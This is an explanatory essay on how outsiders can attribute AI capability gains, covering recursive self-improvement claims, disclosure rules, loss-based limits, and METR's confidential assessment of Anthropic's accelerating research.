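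In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement, here meaning AI that helps researchers build its successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, writes of "a significant factor" in the lab's improved standing among competitors. Both articles retell the same interview, which Faridi attributes to the Financial Times, so they count as one source. They also differ on what the AI help supposedly caused, which matters because a lab can improve its standing by releasing models sooner without speeding up its research.

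Both accounts can be true, because they may use different comparisons. Google's report compares DeepMind's recent pace with its earlier pace. Calling something a major factor usually means comparing the recent pace with what it would have been without that factor. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI help could have kept the pace steady when it would otherwise have fallen.

A real speed-up could also be too small to show up in benchmark scores. In the model that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, progress grows with labour to the power 0.55. If compute stayed the same, AI tools that raised effective labour by 20% would speed up progress by only about 10%. Researchers might well notice this in their daily work, but it would hardly show in a few months of scores.

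The accounts may also be compatible because Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu may have meant the later ones. If he meant Argon's gain above the trend, the accounts do conflict, because Google's explanation of that gain did not include AI help.

Figures on AI-written code are inconclusive. The News International reports that the share of code changes in which AI did roughly three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If writing code had been the main limit on DeepMind's research, such a large change should have shown up in the index. Either something else limits the research, such as compute for experiments, or the benefits take longer to appear.

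Google also had different incentives on the two occasions. Evidence that AI was rapidly speeding up AI research would have strengthened the case for stricter safeguards in a safety report, but in the financial press it helps justify spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis". Sekhon also admitted that today's revenue can't justify the spending, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

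A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, though it may still be true. Suppose an executive would credit self-improvement 90% of the time if it contributed a lot to the gain and 60% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the executive's statement would raise the probability that self-improvement contributed a lot from 20% to 27%. Anthropic also had a motive to announce that outsiders overestimate its compute, because this makes its researchers look efficient.

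For Argon, the October account deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remark. It concerns a named model and a measured trend, though the index is Google's own, while his remark gives no number or baseline. His version would gain support if the index rose faster over the next few models without a matching increase in compute.

### Four steps for weighing a claim

The same procedure works for leaks, press reports and executives' remarks. For example, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) claims that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If this is true, none of the gains between those models came from improvements in the original pretraining.

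1. Find the origin and note its exact wording. Kourabi and Patel wrote this for SemiAnalysis in January 2026. In June 2025, the same newsletter had described only o1 as GPT-4o plus RL, so the claim had grown to cover o3 and a whole series of later models.

2. Count the independent sources. The same two people wrote both articles, so together they are one source. Anyone who repeats the claim and cites them adds nothing, but a reporter who confirmed it with someone else at OpenAI would.

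3. Check access and motive. SemiAnalysis has industry contacts, but the article doesn't identify anyone who worked on these models. The two had argued in June that RL was the main route to better models, and in January they presented OpenAI as the best example. That gives them a reason to exaggerate how much the models have in common.

4. Ask what the claim predicts, then look. Models with the same base should have the same pretraining loss, and GPT-4o, o1 and o3 very nearly do. Separate training runs could also end with similar losses, so this evidence might be three times as likely if the models share a base as if they don't. Starting from 43%, that gives 69%, as much as a second independent source would.

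The fourth step also shows where the claim is probably too broad. GPT-5.2 belongs to the GPT-5 series and had been out for almost four weeks when the January article appeared. But it lacks the dip in knowledge of late 2023 that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share, which suggests a new pretraining run. An outsider can reasonably rely on the claim to explain o3's gain over GPT-4o, but should not use it to rule out pretraining as a cause of GPT-5.2's gain.

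## What developers would need to disclose

Outside tests disagree on whether GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base model. OpenAI could settle the question in one sentence, but no law requires it to tell the public. The rules now in force are mostly about safety, and where they cover training, developers give most of the useful information to officials rather than the public.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed especially little about training data and training compute. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the drop overstates how much less any one company disclosed. The total score is also only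 a rough guide to whether outsiders can explain a benchmark gain, because companies earn points for unrelated disclosures, such as their usage policies.

The European Union's AI Act requires the most disclosure about training. Developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. DeepSeek V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and Qwen3-235B-A22B on about 36 trillion. Both fall in the top band, so a developer could more than double its training text and still report the same band.

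Developers must also keep technical documentation ready in case the EU's AI Office requests it. This covers the number of parameters, training compute, training time and main design choices. The Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the Act, includes a form for these details. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of them but doesn't require it. An official with the completed form would know far more than the public does, but still not enough to divide a gain between pretraining and RL.

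California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must publish a short report giving the model's release date, its intended uses and a summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't require figures for data, parameters or compute, and companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but, like California's law, won't help explain a benchmark score.

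### What each disclosure would settle

A developer could remove most of the confounds that keep outsiders from attributing its gains correctly by disclosing a sentence or a few numbers, without publishing its data or parameters. This table starts with the disclosures that would settle the most questions for the least commercial harm. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much harm any of these disclosures would do.

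| Disclosure | Confound it removes | Commercial cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Full test settings, with the old model retested under them** | Scaffold, token budget, grader, luck | Almost none |
| **Whether the model shares a base with an earlier one** | An unannounced pretraining run | Small |
| **Contamination checks, and the benchmarks the developer trained towards** | Leaks and practice for the test | Small, but possibly embarrassing |
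| **Loss on a held-out corpus** | Better pretraining mistaken for better post-training | Moderate |
| **Growth in compute at each training stage** | More compute mistaken for better methods | Moderate |
| **Scores before and after post-training** | A gain credited to the wrong stage | Moderate |
| **A few leave-one-out ablations** | Any change the developer tests this way | High |

Developers already publish much of the first item, but they usually leave out the old model's score under the new conditions and the results for each question. A list of which questions each model passed or failed would let anyone calculate the standard error of a gain properly, and it would give rivals almost nothing to copy.

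Anthropic set a precedent for the second item when it stated that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters. A developer that says a new model shares an older model's base should also disclose whether it trained that base further on new text. Otherwise, the training data could have changed substantially even though the developer describes the base as "the same".

A contamination check would miss legitimate practice, so the third item includes the benchmarks that a developer trained towards or used to choose between versions. METR ran into this problem when it measured how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as Anthropic's own earlier trend, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the gap may exist because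 the benchmarks understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If every company listed its target benchmarks, outsiders could start to tell these explanations apart.

To work out how much of a gain came from compute, outsiders need the ratio of the two models' compute more than either total. A developer could report, for example, that pretraining compute grew by half and RL compute grew fourfold, without revealing the amount of either. An approximate ratio is enough. At the rate Mertens and colleagues found, a 30% error in the ratio would move a predicted score near 70% by about 2 points. Outside guesses about compute can be wrong several-fold. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold also needs the total, but the developer can disclose it privately.

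Even with scores from before and after post-training, readers can still credit RL with a gain that came from better data late in pretraining. The developer can fix this without new pretraining by running two more experiments, one applying the new post-training to the old base model and the other applying the old post-training to the new base model. In the imaginary example of better data and more RL, these experiments produce the scores of 55 and 50, which outsiders never see.

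Leave-one-out ablations would be more informative. If a developer made five changes, removing each in turn would raise the number of known scores from two to seven. Removing the new scaffold or the larger token budget only requires retesting the model. Removing the new data requires another pretraining run, which for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million in rented chips. No company will spend that to satisfy outsiders. But developers usually try a change on small models before a large run, so they already have small-scale ablations. Disclosing these would be informative if the developer tested several model sizes.

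Ablations come closest to showing what caused the gain. They rank last only because the same results would show competitors exactly what to copy.

### Loss as a shared standard

OpenAI and Anthropic have already published one item from the middle of the table. Pachocki proposes using loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards, as well as to explain gains. In Kaplan's summary, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

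A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute. If a company finds a way to train an equally good base model with a tenth of the operations, it can stay under the compute limit, but its loss will still reach the loss limit. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who isn't sure that loss is the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone. Tenobrus's reason is that more efficient use of compute seems to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

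Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He says it does not reflect RL at all. A company could also stop improving its base model at the limit and keep improving the product, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. Mowshowitz thinks that a measure of pretraining alone leaves out at least half of what matters.

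A developer could also change the number without changing the product much. Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and the loss drops noticeably as they do. If a company measured the loss before this reduction and left the reduction to a later stage of training, its base model would look weaker than it was. The format of the training data can have a similar effect. A model that has seen most of its code in an unusual layout will predict ordinary files less well, but a little extra training can correct this. Customers use the finished model, so neither trick would do the company much commercial harm.

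If a developer raised its measured loss by 0.02 in this way, it would hide about 11 months of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026, or about seven weeks at OpenAI's pace since February. An outsider would also credit post-training with a gain that came from pretraining. Developers have little reason to do this while loss is only published on a chart, but they would have one if crossing a limit meant they had to stop.

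Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures loss on its own text and with its own tokenizer. Mowshowitz would accept this at first, since the change in loss between models in the same family matters most. A real standard would need an outside body to hold a collection of unpublished, human-written text that included more than code. The body would report loss per character, specify the point in training at which companies measure it, and replace the text regularly so that nobody could train on it. Ivanov's tests on open models suggest that taking the measurement isn't difficult, but it may be hard to persuade companies to run their unreleased models on somebody else's text.

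### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A company can show its most sensitive evidence to an outside assessor who promises to keep it confidential. METR tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to learn how much of the company's faster research progress came from AI and how much from hiring, compute and other causes.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends partly on what caused a gain in capabilities. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capabilities must be advancing twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must be plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged from the public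 version alone that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR had unusually good access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes METR's list of what it had access to: data on pretraining and RL, the training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed staff about fifteen times. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, which costs very little compared with training a model. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

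Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate from AECI scores alone ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the scores are analyzed. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is even more uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. Short summaries omit much of this detail. The one attached to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning well-specified tasks.

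Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but not most of its best evidence for them. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider trying to explain Anthropic's gains would want the estimates of algorithmic progress more than almost any of the other missing material.

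The access still revealed information missing from the public documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

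Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These disclosures help readers judge the report, but readers still have to take METR's word for the central conclusion.

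Redaction was less of a problem when METR asked other questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers misalignment risks from the AI agents that four participating companies use internally. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. An explanation of why models improved helps rivals build better ones, unlike an example of an agent misbehaving, which may embarrass the company. Confidential access is therefore likely to leave the public with less evidence about why models improved than about most other questions.

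### Redrawing the surviving chart

Readers of METR's report could at least examine its chart of AECI scores, which included several unreleased models. dprkay was uneasy about how strongly METR's trend lines framed the data, and had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart without them. Claude then drew versions with only public models, with only Opus models, and with several other trend lines, including one that showed the jump followed by a milder acceleration.

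The unreleased models had names like "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early", so dprkay had to guess how they were related to other models. Two of them shared dates with public models, and dprkay took them to be other checkpoints of the same pretrained models. The gaps within these pairs were 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at METR's rate. dprkay also assumed that Model 4 belonged to the Mythos family because of its timing and high score. Anyone who sorts the models into families differently will draw different lines. Anthropic could have prevented this guesswork by labelling each point with its model family and shared base.

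METR's statement that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration was also hard to interpret. At first dprkay took this to rule out a one-off jump from a larger model, then realised it might only mean that compute had not grown faster afterwards. A chart of each model's training compute would show which reading is right.

The statement doesn't clearly rule out nostalgebraist's explanation either, that large-scale RL for reasoning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. If Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to RL, its total compute could have grown at the usual rate while its RL compute grew much faster. METR saw the compute figures for each domain and may well know whether this happened. The public would learn a great deal from knowing RL's share of training compute in early 2025 and in 2026.

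The extra points were useful even with poor labels. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the argument that Mythos Preview was a single step and the pace had not otherwise changed, which someone could still make from the public models alone. Including the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay also came to accept that progress is now about twice as fast, but thinks this is recent and that the factor was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. They now disagree mainly about when the pace changed.

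### The case for secrecy

On 4 December, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, the company refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told the committee's chair that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

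The argument about acceleration is serious, partly because even a vague disclosure can help a rival. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1-preview, yet four months later DeepSeek released R1, which learned in a similar way. DeepSeek may already have been working on this, but a competitor that knows an approach has succeeded can better decide where to use its compute. Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast could reasonably want the causes of each gain to stay secret.

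But that reasoning applies mainly to the bottom half of the table. Disclosing test settings, contamination checks and the identity of a base model would prevent many false attributions and hardly speed up anyone else's work.

Companies may also overestimate how sensitive their information is. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes in the post on OpenAI's loss figures, suspected that the unredacted METR report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he is right, Anthropic withheld those figures on 5 November and published them 29 days later, after OpenAI had published its own. Kaplan described Anthropic's release as a response in kind. Commercial harm depends on what rivals disclose, so companies that publish together lose less than a company that publishes alone. Publishing together doesn't resolve the worry about acceleration, since all the companies would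 learn from one another.

Delaying disclosure would help with both problems. An ablation that separated the effects of RL and longer reasoning in o1 would be of little use to a competitor now, but forecasters could still learn from it how the two interact. An ablation that old would be useless for deciding whether a company has crossed a safety threshold this month. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, oversight can happen only between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. Developers would therefore have to give current information to officials or assessors first, and to the public later.

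Officials may need legal powers to get this information. The Commons committee asked Anthropic for it, and the company declined. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. The EU's AI Office can already demand technical documentation, but a description of how a company trained a model doesn't show how many benchmark points each change added.

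An assessor with confidential access could also answer narrow questions that outsiders had submitted in advance. Outsiders could ask, for example, whether the share of Anthropic's training compute that goes to RL more than doubled during 2025, whether GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share a base model, or whether Mythos Preview would have lost more than half of its gain on GraphWalks if it had not trained on exercises that resemble the test. Yes-or-no answers would reveal very little about how to build a model, and would settle questions that outsiders have so far had to argue about using token counts, trend lines and guesses.
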